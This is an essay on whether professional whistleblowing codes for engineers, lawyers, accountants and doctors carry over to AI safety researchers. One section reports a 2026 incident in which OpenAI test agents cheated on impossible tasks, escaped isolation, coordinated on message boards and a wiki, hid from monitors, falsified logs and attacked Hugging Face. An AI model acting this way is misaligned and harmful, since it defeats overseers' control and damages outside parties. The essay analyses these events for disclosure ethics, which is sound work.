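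Many engineering courses have since taught LeMessurier's conduct as a model. In a 2002 essay, *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, Eugene Kremer questioned this because of the misleading public statements and the long silence that kept other engineers from learning from the mistake. More recent work by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also raises doubts about the danger, suggesting that angled winds would not have strained a building of this shape more than winds hitting its sides directly. Much of the story depends on LeMessurier's memory, and it remains uncertain which student prompted him to recheck his figures.

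LeMessurier did the most important thing the NSPE code requires when he told the client and the authorities who could act. He deserves credit for this even if his calculations were too pessimistic, because he had to decide using the analysis he had. But the public announcement left out the risk of collapse, which was certainly material, and the code forbids engineers to make statements "omitting a material fact". The best defense of the secrecy is that repairs were under way and officials could have ordered an evacuation if a storm approached. That defense would not apply to the tester's company, which has not accepted that there is a problem or told anyone who could check.

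### Bouville's objection

Mathieu Bouville thinks the whole approach is inconsistent. His paper *Whistle-blowing and morality* (2007) starts from the usual reading of the NSPE code, that whistleblowing is mandatory because the public's safety comes before the employer's interests. But people also call whistleblowers heroes or saints. Heroes do more than their duty, so an engineer who is required to blow the whistle can't be a hero for doing it.

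He also objects that the codes require sacrifices without accounting for what the engineer would lose. In one study he cites, two thirds of the whistleblowers had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. Ethicists often respond that other duties, such as supporting a family, can outweigh the duty to blow the whistle. Bouville calls this bad faith, because it disguises self-interest as another duty and leaves whistleblowing "always mandatory except when it is not". He argues that people would save more lives than any whistleblower by selling everything they own to feed the starving, yet almost nobody does this. He thinks it would be more honest to admit that whistleblowing is a choice.

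The argument about heroes is the weaker part. People admire firefighters who enter a burning building even though it is their job, because doing one's duty can take great courage. The codes also do not call anyone a hero, so at most Bouville has found a conflict between the codes and the way some people praise whistleblowers.

His complaint about cost is stronger. Other considerations can outweigh a duty without making it incoherent, as when someone breaks a lunch promise to help at a car crash. But he is right that an engineer who fears losing a career should be able to say so without inventing a duty to keep that career. The Board of Ethical Review avoids the inconsistency by being strict, though this asks a great deal of engineers it cannot protect. It ruled in Case 88-6 that a danger to the public creates a duty even when the engineer will probably be fired, and in Case 82-5 that waste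 alone creates only a right.

The comparison with giving away all one's possessions also leaves out the engineer's role. States license engineers to protect the public, as the board pointed out in Case 88-6. A license lets an engineer do work that others may not do, and it is fair to ask for something in return. AI researchers have no such privilege, so any special duty they have must come from something else, such as their knowledge of the danger or their part in creating it.

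### Who can enforce the codes

AI researchers usually don't hold an engineering license. Most US states let a company's own staff design its products without one, and no state requires a license to train or test an AI model. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects its members to follow its code, while state boards license engineers and can discipline those they license. A researcher who is neither a member nor a license holder may find the code persuasive, but neither the NSPE nor a state board can punish them for ignoring it.

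The IEEE and ACM codes are closer to AI researchers' work, and some researchers belong to one society or both. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, all members commit to the IEEE code when they join. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) extends the complaints procedure to non-members only if they are taking part in IEEE activities. A non-member who falsified a talk at an IEEE conference might therefore face a complaint. Silence about a dangerous model at work would be harder to pursue, because IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* limits reviews to conduct with a clear connection to the society's own policies, operations or interests. A complainant could argue that the code of ethics is one of those policies, but the document's examples concern IEEE's own affairs.

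The ACM wrote its code for all computing professionals, including students, but requires only its members to commit to it. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to suspension or expulsion, and an ACM enforcement procedure also allows the organization to ban people from its conferences and publications. A publication ban could hurt a researcher whose reputation depends on papers, but would matter less to someone whose employer keeps most of their work secret. The ACM cannot stop anyone from working in AI.

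The societies can do even less for a researcher who follows the code and loses a job over it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the IEEE set up a committee in 1978, after BART, that could discipline members and support those whose careers were at risk because they had acted ethically. The IEEE later narrowed this help. A reform proposal published by ETHW, a website on engineering history, quotes rules that barred the ethics committee from advising individuals and from taking part in disputes between employees and employers. The IEEE code still forbids members to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. That rule could apply to a manager who is an IEEE member, but it does not apply to the company.

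The codes can have some influence even without penalties. A company could write the ACM code into its employment contracts, or promise not to punish staff who follow it. The tester could also cite the rule on machine learning when asking for new runs, which would make the request look less like a personal quarrel. A court might use the codes to help decide what a reasonable researcher would have done, though it would not have to follow them.

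The larger difference is that an engineer who refuses to sign can hold up construction where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal on a building's plans. The owner then has to fix the problem or find another engineer willing to risk a license. The tester can also refuse to approve the system card, but the company can publish it without the tester's name and release the model on schedule.

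## What doctors, lawyers and accountants must do

Patients and clients would tell a therapist or lawyer little if they expected it to be repeated. These professions therefore promise stricter secrecy than engineers do, but their rules still make exceptions for danger. Accountants and UK doctors, who often learn about wrongdoing by their own employers, have rules for that situation too. The exceptions differ in how serious and how certain the danger must be, who may be told, and whether disclosure is required or optional.

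### Therapists

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he would kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and stopped the attempt to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

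These are her parents' allegations, which the Supreme Court of California assumed to be true while it decided whether they could sue. Justice Tobriner (1976), writing for the majority in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also binds a therapist who, by the standards of the profession, should have recognized the danger. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, or calling the police. The therapist should be discreet and reveal no more than is needed to avert the danger.

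People do not normally have a legal duty to warn strangers about someone else's violence. The court made an exception because of the therapist's relationship with the patient. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

Like the tester with the biological-weapons results, Moore had raised the alarm and been overruled by a superior. The court called a duty to prevail over one's superior "rather onerous", and found that state law protected Moore from a lawsuit over the failure to confine Poddar. But it let the parents sue both him and his superior for failing to warn their daughter.

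The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that therapists had to exercise only the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a mistake visible in hindsight would not prove negligence. A warning also harms a patient less than confinement does, so the court did not demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard it had recently set for committing someone as a mentally disordered sex offender.

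Justice Mosk accepted the duty only for therapists who had predicted violence. He did not think the profession had standards for judging what a therapist should have predicted. California's legislature came closer to his view in 1985, when it limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient had told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association publishes model rules that each US state can adopt or change. Its *Rule 1.6* (2024) allows a lawyer to reveal a client's information as far as the lawyer reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if the client has not broken any law.

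An earlier version of the ABA rule let lawyers disclose a harm only if it was imminent. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* illustrates the problem with an imaginary company that dumps plutonium, which will take years to poison the groundwater. A lawyer who knew about it would have had to keep quiet because the deaths were too far off. The ABA has since dropped the imminence requirement.

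Harm does not have to be imminent to be "reasonably certain." Under the official comments that accompany New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.6. Confidentiality of Information*, the term also covers "a present and substantial threat" of later harm if the lawyer does nothing. For example, a lawyer whose client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply may tell the authorities if there is a substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will get a life-threatening or debilitating disease.

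When practical, the lawyer should first try to persuade the client to fix the problem. A lawyer who stays silent does not violate the model rule, but some states are stricter. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires disclosure in these circumstances, as does the Illinois rule quoted in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*. An Illinois lawyer had asked the association whether the rule required him to tell a court about a client who could not stop using heroin. Under the model rule, he could have decided for himself without risking punishment for staying silent.

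A separate rule covers lawyers who work for an organization. Their client is the organization, not its executives. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a lawyer who knows that someone there is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the organization substantial injury must act in its best interest. This usually means taking the matter to a higher authority within the organization, and if necessary to the highest, ordinarily the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may reveal information outside the organization, but only to prevent substantial injury to it. According to D.C. Bar guidance, the D.C. version of the rule does not include this permission.

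Rule 1.13 therefore protects the public only indirectly. It would not allow a lawyer at an AI company who learned of a deadly but legal risk to report it outside the company, so the lawyer would have to rely on Rule 1.6. The lawyer has more freedom inside the company, because comments published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch allow lawyers to take any sufficiently important matter to the board, even when the rule does not require it.

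Two details of Rule 1.13 are relevant to the OpenAI dismissals. Lawyers who reasonably believe they were fired for following the rule must do what they think necessary to make sure the board knows about the firing. AI researchers have no such duty, though a dismissed researcher could write to the board without breaking a promise of secrecy. The rule's permission to disclose information outside the organization does not cover what a lawyer learns while investigating a suspected violation for the organization. A company could argue by analogy that staff who investigate its incidents owe it extra secrecy, because colleagues will be less frank with an investigator who might repeat what they say.

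### Accountants

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that many countries use. Its rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations, known as NOCLAR, took effect in 2017. IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) traces them to the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, including Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat. Regulators worried that confidentiality was delaying reports to the authorities, and that auditors who suspected a crime simply resigned.

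The code has separate rules for accountants in public practice, but those for accountants employed by a company are closest to an AI researcher's situation. Under the text in IESBA (2025), a senior accountant who suspects that the employer is breaking the law must:

1. understand what has happened, which laws apply, and who might suffer;
2. discuss it with an immediate superior, or with the next level up if that superior seems to be involved;
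3. have the matter communicated to the board or an equivalent body, and try to get the damage repaired or prevented;
4. decide whether the external auditor needs to know; and
5. judge whether the response was good enough, and whether the public interest calls for further action.

Further action can include telling an appropriate authority even when no law requires it. The accountant must consider whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably approve. Relevant factors include how urgent the matter is, whether there is credible evidence of substantial harm, whether an authority can investigate, and whether the law gives credible protection against retaliation. One of the code's examples is an employer likely to sell products harmful to public health or safety. Resigning does not replace other action that might be needed, although in some countries it may be the only option.

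If a breach of the law is imminent and would cause substantial harm, a senior accountant may report it to the authority immediately. The accountant must first consider discussing the matter with management, but does not have to discuss it. Junior accountants have lighter duties. They must tell a superior, and may report outside the organization in exceptional circumstances. The code does not allow any disclosure that would be illegal.

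By July 2026, 14 of 23 European jurisdictions had fully adopted these rules and 2 had partly adopted them, according to Accountancy Europe's *Post Implementation Review of NOCLAR survey* (2026). Most of the others had equivalent rules of some kind. France uses its own codes, and its law requires company auditors to report illegal acts to the public prosecutor.

### Doctors in the UK

*Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety*, from the UK's regulator of doctors, the General Medical Council, requires every doctor to raise concerns when colleagues or workplace systems compromise patients' safety or care. Doctors do not need proof, and they can justify a mistaken report if they reasonably believed it and made it honestly through appropriate channels.

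A doctor should normally raise a concern first with a manager or a senior doctor. The doctor should contact a regulator if the local people responsible seem to be part of the problem, if their response was inadequate, or if patients face an immediate serious risk and the regulator can act. A doctor may consider going public only after doing everything possible inside the organization or with the right outside body, and only with good reason to believe that patients are still in danger. The doctor must also get advice before going public and keep patients' information confidential.

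The GMC lets doctors who go public disclose information that embarrasses the hospital, but not information that identifies a patient. It also forbids doctors to sign contracts meant to stop them from raising safety concerns. Under that rule, a doctor could not have accepted a lifelong ban on criticism like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements if it covered patient safety.

### The rules compared

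| Rule | Harm | Certainty and timing | Outside recipient | Allowed or compulsory | Internal steps first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | Serious violence to another person | The therapist predicts it, or should have; it need not be imminent | The victim, someone who can warn them, or the police | Compulsory if reasonable care calls for it | Not required |
| ABA Rule 1.6(b)(1) | Death or substantial bodily harm | Reasonably certain, now or later | Not specified | Allowed; compulsory in some states | Persuade the client, where practicable |
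| ABA Rule 1.13 | Substantial injury to the organization | A clear violation of law, with injury reasonably certain | Not specified | Going to the board can be compulsory; going outside is allowed | Yes |
| NOCLAR, for employed accountants | Substantial harm to investors, creditors, employees or the public | Credible evidence of a breach of law, past or expected | An authority that can investigate | Allowed, unless the law requires or forbids it | Yes, but a senior accountant may skip them if the breach is imminent |
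| GMC, telling a regulator | Danger to patients' safety or care | Reasonable belief | The GMC or another body that can investigate | Doctors "should" do it | Yes, unless local managers are part of the problem or the risk is immediate |
| GMC, going public | Continuing risk of harm to patients | Good reason to believe it | Anyone | Allowed | Yes, or the right outside body |

Each profession's rules would require or allow the tester to do something different. A UK doctor whose manager had dismissed a similar concern without good reason should go to a regulator. A lawyer could reveal the danger if it was substantial enough, but would usually be free to stay silent. A junior accountant would go to the next level of management if the manager seemed to be involved, and could go outside the organization only in exceptional circumstances and only over a suspected breach of law. Under California's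 SB 53, a false system card might be such a breach, but an accurate card for a dangerous model probably would not be.

A therapist in the tester's position would have the strongest duty, but only after concluding that the danger was real. A tester who only thinks the runs need repeating has not reached that conclusion.

### Whether the duties work

Dissenting in *Tarasoff*, Justice Clark predicted that the ruling would cause a net increase in violence. He argued that some dangerous people would avoid treatment, others would hide their thoughts from their therapists, and a warning would destroy the trust on which treatment depends. He also predicted that therapists worried about lawsuits would lock up harmless patients, and cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act.

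The economist Griffin Edwards tested the prediction about violence in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), using the fact that US states adopted different duties at different times. Edwards estimated that laws making warnings mandatory, which were meant to save lives, raised homicides by 5 percent.

The estimate has serious limits. States did not adopt these laws at random, and a state that acted after a notorious killing may have differed from its neighbors in other ways that affected crime. Homicide statistics also do not show whether patients avoided treatment or therapists turned dangerous people away. Since therapists' patients commit only a small share of homicides, a 5 percent rise in the total would require a very large change in how those patients behaved. The study does not prove Clark's objection, but it is a good reason to take it seriously.

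In *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984), Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch surveyed therapists about the *Tarasoff* ruling. Many wrongly thought that it always required a warning, though it requires only reasonable care, and therapists outside California often felt bound by it too. Surveys like this can measure what therapists believe, but not whether anyone is safer. They do suggest that the people who have to follow a carefully worded duty may understand it as a much cruder rule, such as "always report".

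A duty to report might have a similar side effect in AI. A company that expected its testers to report every bad result could run fewer tests or hire testers who asked fewer questions. This would be easier to prevent in AI because a government can require companies to test their models, whereas it can hardly require potentially violent people to confide in a therapist.

There is less evidence about accountants. Between April and July 2026, IESBA surveyed users of its rules to find out whether the rules had achieved their purpose. *Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations (NOCLAR) Post-Implementation Reviews (PIRs)* (2026) schedules an analysis of the answers for the board's December meeting. Most of the responses listed in *Take the NOCLAR PIR Survey in Word!* (2026) came from accountancy bodies, accounting firms, banks and other companies. These respondents can describe practical problems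 well, but they are unlikely to include an accountant who kept quiet and regretted it.

One of those bodies, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, told IESBA that most of its members' questions about the rules concerned money laundering (ACCA's *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026)). Many countries already have laws that require accountants to report suspected money laundering, so these questions may be weak evidence of how often accountants use their discretion to report something else.

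Senior people can also find it hard to speak up. IESBA (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the accounting firm EY in which 68 percent of senior finance leaders did not feel confident about always speaking up when they disagreed with the consensus. The question covered all kinds of disagreement, so the figure might differ for a suspected crime.

The GMC has acknowledged that doctors still face barriers to reporting safety concerns. Its guidance dates from 2012, and Pulse's *GMC to update its advice for doctors reporting patient safety concerns* reports that the GMC has asked doctors how to reduce those barriers.

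### What AI researchers lack

A UK doctor can phone a confidential GMC helpline for advice and then report to a body with the power to investigate. An AI researcher may find an agency that accepts reports about a company, but no agency supervises how AI researchers do their jobs. Under NOCLAR, there is more reason to disclose if an authority can act on the report. By that standard, the case for disclosing a concern about AI is often weaker, although the lack of such an authority does not reduce the danger.

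AI researchers also lack a license. Licensed professionals can lose theirs for keeping quiet, but that risk can also strengthen their position against an employer. A doctor whose manager orders silence can answer that obeying might end the doctor's career, and any replacement the hospital hired would have to say the same. If an AI researcher objects, the manager can assign the work to someone else.

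The lack of an agreed standard of practice matters most for the duty in *Tarasoff*. A court can ask other therapists what a competent colleague would have noticed, although Mosk doubted that their answers would be worth much. A court would find it even harder to decide what a competent AI researcher should conclude from 3 alarming runs out of 10. Mosk's narrower version of the duty would work better in AI, because it would bind researchers who had actually concluded that a model was dangerous without punishing those who had missed the signs.

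The tester also cannot name anyone who will die. *Tarasoff* is a poor guide here, since it concerns an intended victim. But in the toxic-waste example, a lawyer may disclose the danger without knowing which residents will fall ill, and doctors may report a faulty system before it harms a particular patient. Flatt's *Disclosing the Danger* goes further and argues that Rule 1.6 could apply to clients' greenhouse gas emissions. That would let lawyers disclose the affairs of a great many ordinary businesses, which is a reason to doubt that the exception should extend that far.

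The tester's case lies between these two. Like the polluted water, a biological weapon could kill particular people, but someone else would first have to decide to use the model to make one and then succeed. The lack of a named victim should not prevent a warning, but these extra steps make it harder to call the deaths reasonably certain.

Several of the exceptions still transfer well. A researcher needs no license to accept the lawyers' view that a present threat of later harm is enough, to accept the doctors' view that an honest and reasonable belief can justify a report to a body equipped to check it, or to ask, as accountants do, what an informed third party would think. The accountants' requirement of a legal breach transfers badly, because so many of the dangers in AI break no law. The GMC protects patients' secrets more strongly than a hospital's, and an AI researcher could similarly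 guard a transcript that would help someone make a weapon more closely than a result that embarrasses the company.

### Proposals to license AI researchers

Licensing could provide some of what AI research lacks. Its advocates can point out that a licensing body would set a minimum standard of competence, give researchers confidential advice, and discipline those who hid a danger. It could also forbid license holders to sign agreements that restrict safety reports, as the General Medical Council does for UK doctors. If the law required a licensed researcher to approve a system card, that researcher could delay a release by refusing to sign.

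Most prominent proposals have aimed at companies instead. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. This would give the government power over developers, but would not by itself protect an employee who disagreed with their employer.

The closest precedent is the long argument over licensing software engineers. The computer scientist David Parnas supported licensing because he thought people who write critical software should have to show they have mastered an established body of knowledge. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had studied the question for the ACM, thought licensing under US engineering law would be impractical and do little for safety. Applicants would have had to pass exams in engineering subjects that many software specialists never study. In 1999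 the ACM opposed licensing as premature. A national licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, but its organizer ended it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

Critics can make the same objections more strongly about AI. Its methods change so quickly that an exam could be out of date within a year, and a license might reassure the public that its holder can judge dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. Licensing everyone who trains a model would also burden students and small laboratories that pose little risk. Large companies might end up writing the standards. A board that can punish researchers for staying silent can also punish them for raising an alarm it considers irresponsible, so a researcher whose early warning was correct might lose the right to work in the field.

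These are strong objections to licensing every AI researcher. They are weaker against licensing only the few people who approve safety assessments of the most capable models, much as only some engineers approve plans for buildings. Such a license would be of little use without an agreed way to run the tests, and the body that issued it would have to be independent of the companies. That body would also have to let license holders report a disagreement without first proving they were right, because requiring proof would leave the tester no better off than now.

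## How grave the danger and how strong the evidence must be

A researcher who cannot prove that a model is dangerous may still have enough evidence to report a concern. The evidence needed depends partly on the allegation, since it is easier to show that a company left a result out of a document than that people will die because of the omission. It also depends on how bad the harm would be, whether disclosure could prevent it, and how much damage a mistaken disclosure would do.

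### Five kinds of concern

The safety concerns a researcher might take outside an AI company fall into five kinds, though one event can raise several.

| Kind of concern | What the researcher has to show | What the company might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Broken law | The company did something the law forbids | Whether the law covers this model or this use of it |
| Broken commitment | The company publicly promised something and did not do it | Whether the promise was as definite as the researcher thinks |
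| False statement | The company told the public or a regulator something untrue or misleading | Whether what it left out mattered |
| Concealed incident | Something went wrong, and the company kept it from people with a claim to know | Who had a claim to know |
| Lawful danger | The company is doing something legal that is likely enough to cause grave harm | How likely the harm is, and how much risk is acceptable |

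A researcher who reports a broken law does not have to argue that the conduct is wrong, because a legislature has already decided that. Reporting a broken commitment is similar if the commitment was precise, but many commitments are vague. In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for safety. The following spring, according to the Sun Journal, some of its safety staff felt pressured to speed through a new test for catastrophic risks in time for a May launch. OpenAI broke its promise if they skipped something it had committed to do, but if they only ran every test faster than they wanted to, the company could reply that the testing had still been rigorous.

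False statements are often the easiest to prove, because the researcher can compare what the company said with its own records. Concealed incidents need more judgment, because nobody expects companies to announce every failed test. A company is concealing an incident if it stays silent when the people affected could protect themselves if they knew, or when an official with the authority to ask about it has done so.

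A concern about a lawful danger is the hardest of these to distinguish from a disagreement about policy. The researcher has no law, promise or record to compare the company's conduct with, and so has to rely on a forecast and a view of how much risk is acceptable. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it, because one of them cares more about the diseases it might help cure.

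A researcher can first ask whether they know something that outsiders do not. Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast can usually argue that from public facts, as Jacob Coxon did. Someone who has seen a model escape from a test, and knows that the company is about to repeat the test, has specific information that the people at risk lack. The researcher can also ask whether they would still object if the company's estimate of the risk were correct. If so, the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which a legislature has a better claim to settle than an employee does.

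Legislators cannot decide what to do about a risk they have never heard of. A company that keeps the relevant facts secret has little basis to complain that an employee has interfered in a decision for elected officials. The researcher may then have good reason to reveal the facts, but should not present their preferred policy as the only safe one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an internal software server as a message board, although OpenAI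 had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own tests until days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a Hugging Face statement that the agents had reached five customer datasets. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

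| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | August |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the message board, and on-call staff let the test continue | August |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software server, and took it offline | August |
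| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | August |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved | July 21, from OpenAI |
| About two months, including June | Agents used a German programming wiki as another message board | By September 7, from Reuters |

On this account, OpenAI announced its part in the break-in a day after finding the evidence, but took much longer to publish the warning signs. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) did not mention the escapes in May and June. The Record pointed out that it also did not say what data the agents had accessed or for how long. A week later, the company added that its models had used exposed login details on a small number of other accounts. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes how a talk at a security conference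 revealed the message board, and how the technical report then disclosed the alerts and the decision to let the test continue. In that report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about "a more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than OpenAI had disclosed. In November, California's attorney general sued the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. These figures come from a party to the lawsuit, and the count may mix trivial incidents with serious ones. If the figures are accurate, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents.

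### What an employee could have reported

By July 7, an OpenAI employee with enough access could have reported that agents had reached the internet without permission in May, that staff had let a test continue in June after agents used it to move through the network, and that agents had since taken over an internal server. Probably very few people knew all of this. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board in early July, or of why it mattered, though a team had noticed it in May. An employee who knew about both could have done a lot of good just by telling those leaders.

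Before the break-in, this would mainly have been a concern about a lawful danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU does require reports of serious incidents, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that its rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed. California has since sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The employee could hardly have known this would happen in July, and still cannot be sure that the state will win.

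The employee might also have alleged that OpenAI had broken a commitment. Outside experts raised that possibility within days of the company's announcement (Nolan, July 2026). To show this, the employee would have needed to identify the threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the evidence that a model had crossed it, and the protection the company then failed to provide. OpenAI said in late July that it would review the incident under that framework after finishing its investigation.

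The company may also have made a false statement. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The July 21 announcement said that the company's tests ran "in a highly isolated environment", but it also explained how agents had got out, so no careful reader would have thought the environment was secure. A reader could still have thought this was the first escape, and an employee who knew about the earlier escapes in May and June could have corrected that impression without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

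The German wiki is the clearest example of an incident that was allegedly concealed. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to it, sharing ways to cheat, hack and hide from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about this for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents like this. Even if there is no standard for publishing them, that is a weak reason for not telling the moderators, who were cleaning up after the agents. OpenAI could have sent them a short message without revealing any technical secrets.

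### Facts and forecasts

A safety concern usually combines a fact with a forecast, and a researcher can be much surer of the fact than of the forecast. On July 7 the employee could have been nearly certain that OpenAI's agents had escaped before, but far less certain that they would attack another company within a week. OpenAI had just blocked the flaws it knew about and removed a shared password from new tests, so a sensible colleague might have thought the problem was solved, though the agents escaped again the next day through a different flaw.

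People still disagree about how predictable the attack was. California's complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). One of the outside investigators, however, was surprised by it (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). These views are partly compatible, since some kind of escape may have been easy to foresee even if an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was not. California also has a legal incentive to make the attack sound predictable. If a specialist who had studied the records was surprised, it would be unfair to expect an employee to have forecast the attack in detail.

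Concerns differ in how much they depend on facts and forecasts. A complaint that a company made a false statement or hid an incident depends mostly on whether it did so, so the researcher should be very sure of that but need not predict much. When a company is doing something dangerous but lawful, everyone may agree on the facts, and the complaint depends almost entirely on the forecast.

In the hypothetical biological-weapons test, the tester can check in a minute that the draft system card omits three runs above the danger threshold. It is harder to judge whether those runs were sound, which is a technical question, and harder still to predict whether anyone will be harmed, because that also depends on what users do with the model. If the tester is 99 percent sure of the omission and 30 percent sure that the runs were sound, it would be misleading to say they are "sure the model is dangerous".

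The tester can reduce the risk of a mistaken warning by reporting the fact and stating the doubt. "Three of ten runs crossed the threshold, the card omits them, and my manager thinks they were faulty" remains true even if the manager is right, unlike "This model will get people killed." An expert can also check the first version, though it is less likely to make headlines, which could be a disadvantage if the tester needs public pressure.

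Even records may be less reliable than they look when a model helped to produce them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to disguise their actions by making a log show a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. A researcher should therefore compare a transcript with another record, such as the server's own logs, before treating it as proof of what the model did.

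### Impartial observers and reasonable belief

De George's test for an obligation to go public is whether the evidence would convince an impartial observer. This is stricter than the UK's rules for doctors, which require a reasonable belief. A belief is reasonable if a person with the same information and training could sensibly hold it, even if it proves false. The two standards differ most when experts disagree. The tester and the manager can hold conflicting beliefs about the three runs that are both reasonable, but an impartial observer who heard them both might not be convinced by either.

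De George's standard protects companies and colleagues from false accusations, and it is good practical advice for the researcher, since people who have to act on a warning will want documents. But it is hard to meet in AI. The company holds most of the evidence, and copying it may break the rules even if the researcher never shows it to anyone. Safety tests are also immature enough that an impartial expert could review excellent records and remain unsure. If nobody had to speak until such an expert was convinced, the duty would hardly ever apply to the dangers that are hardest to measure.

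Reasonable belief is an easier standard to meet, perhaps too easy, depending on what the belief must be about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers an imagined US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Existing protection for staff of government contractors requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting disclosures based on a reasonable belief that they would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard suits forecasts better because the researcher would not have to show that a disaster was already developing. But it is incomplete as a rule for deciding whether to disclose, because a leak could make a catastrophe very slightly less likely and still do more harm than good.

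The company also bears a burden of proof. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead, criticized an OpenAI blog post on safety for implying that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" (quoted in Fortune (2025)). He was writing about when a company should slow down, which is a separate question from when an employee may break a promise, but the tester can use the same point. A company that states in a system card that its model is below the danger threshold should be able to support that claim. The tester can show that three unexplained runs leave the claim unsupported without proving that the model is dangerous.

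### Deriving a threshold

Both standards demand the same quality of evidence whether a disclosure might save one person or a million. People usually accept weaker evidence when the danger is great and a false alarm costs little. A smell of smoke is a good enough reason to empty a theater, though it would not be enough to convict anyone of arson. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how the required evidence should vary. It uses five quantities:

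- *p* is the probability that the concern is correct.
- *L* is the harm that would follow, on average, if the concern is correct and nobody acts.
- *e* is the chance that disclosure would prevent that harm.
- *C* is the damage that disclosure would do if the concern is wrong, such as delaying a useful model, ruining an honest manager's reputation, and making people slower to believe the next warning.
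- *K* is the cost of disclosing either way, including the broken promise, the researcher's career, and greater secrecy inside the company.

*L*, *C* and *K* have to be in the same units of harm. *L* already includes the uncertainty about whether anyone will misuse the model, so *p* covers only the uncertainty about whether the model is as dangerous as the researcher thinks. For instance, if 1 in 100 dangerous releases would lead to an attack that does 100,000 units of harm, *L* is 1,000.

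1. If the concern is correct, disclosure prevents *eL* units of harm on average. Since this has probability *p*, the expected benefit is *peL*.
2. If the concern is wrong, disclosure does *C* units of damage. This has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected damage is (1 − *p*)*C*.
3. Disclosure also costs *K* in both cases, so it does more good than harm when *peL* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *K*.
4. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*eL* + *C*) > *C* + *K*.
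5. Dividing by *eL* + *C* gives the threshold: ***p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*eL* + *C*)**.

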